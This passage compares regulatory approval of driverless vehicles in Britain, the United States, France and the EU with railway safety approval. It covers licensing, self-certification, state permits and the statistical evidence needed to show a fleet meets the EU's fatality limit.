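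The British system resembles railway approval. The government has to authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and a named company remains responsible for how it drives. A service with no one in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame, as Britain's rail accident investigators do.

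But British railways must also reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A metro operator that has matched the safety of older lines may still have to add a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Comparing a driverless car with a careful driver does not by itself create that duty. It may allow a developer to stop improving the car once it reaches the required level, although the aim of making roads safer overall favours further improvement.

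### Approval after the fact in America

American federal law does not require a regulator to approve a car before its maker sells it. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mainly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. A robotaxi can meet these standards without any federal examination of its driving software. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, collects crash reports and can require a recall if it finds a defect.

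States decide whether driverless services may use their roads, and their rules differ greatly. California requires a permit from its motor vehicle department and, for passenger services, one from its utilities commission. These agencies can withdraw or restrict permission, as the department did with Waymo's freeway driving. In other states, a company may need little more than registration and insurance.

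This approach lets companies collect evidence from real traffic quickly. Waymo could hardly have driven hundreds of millions of driverless miles if it had first needed railway-style approval based on such a record. However, other road users, who have not agreed to take part in a trial, bear part of the risk while the evidence accumulates.

| System | Standard | Assessment before service | Final permission |
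|---|---|---|---|
| French metro | At least as safe overall as comparable systems | Independent approved body and state experts | Prefect |
| French automated road service | The same, allowing for foreseeable traffic | Independent approved body | Organisation responsible for the service |
| British automated vehicle | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Government authorities | Government, with further permission for passenger services |
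| American robotaxi | Federal equipment standards and any state rules | Largely the company itself | Varies by state |

None of these road systems carried over the railways' exact form of evidence. French law does not require a minibus to run software that has been proved correct, or its pedestrian detector to reach SIL 4, and no regulator can give a city street the protection of a metro tunnel. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles come closest to a railway-style number, with an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but they let manufacturers justify other measures.

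That limit applies to deaths from the operation of a whole vehicle, whereas a SIL 4 rate applies to dangerous failures of a single protection function. A fleet would need to drive for about 30 million hours without a death to show by driving alone that it meets the limit. At 25 mph, this is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance in Waymo's published comparison. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on other evidence when they first apply for approval.
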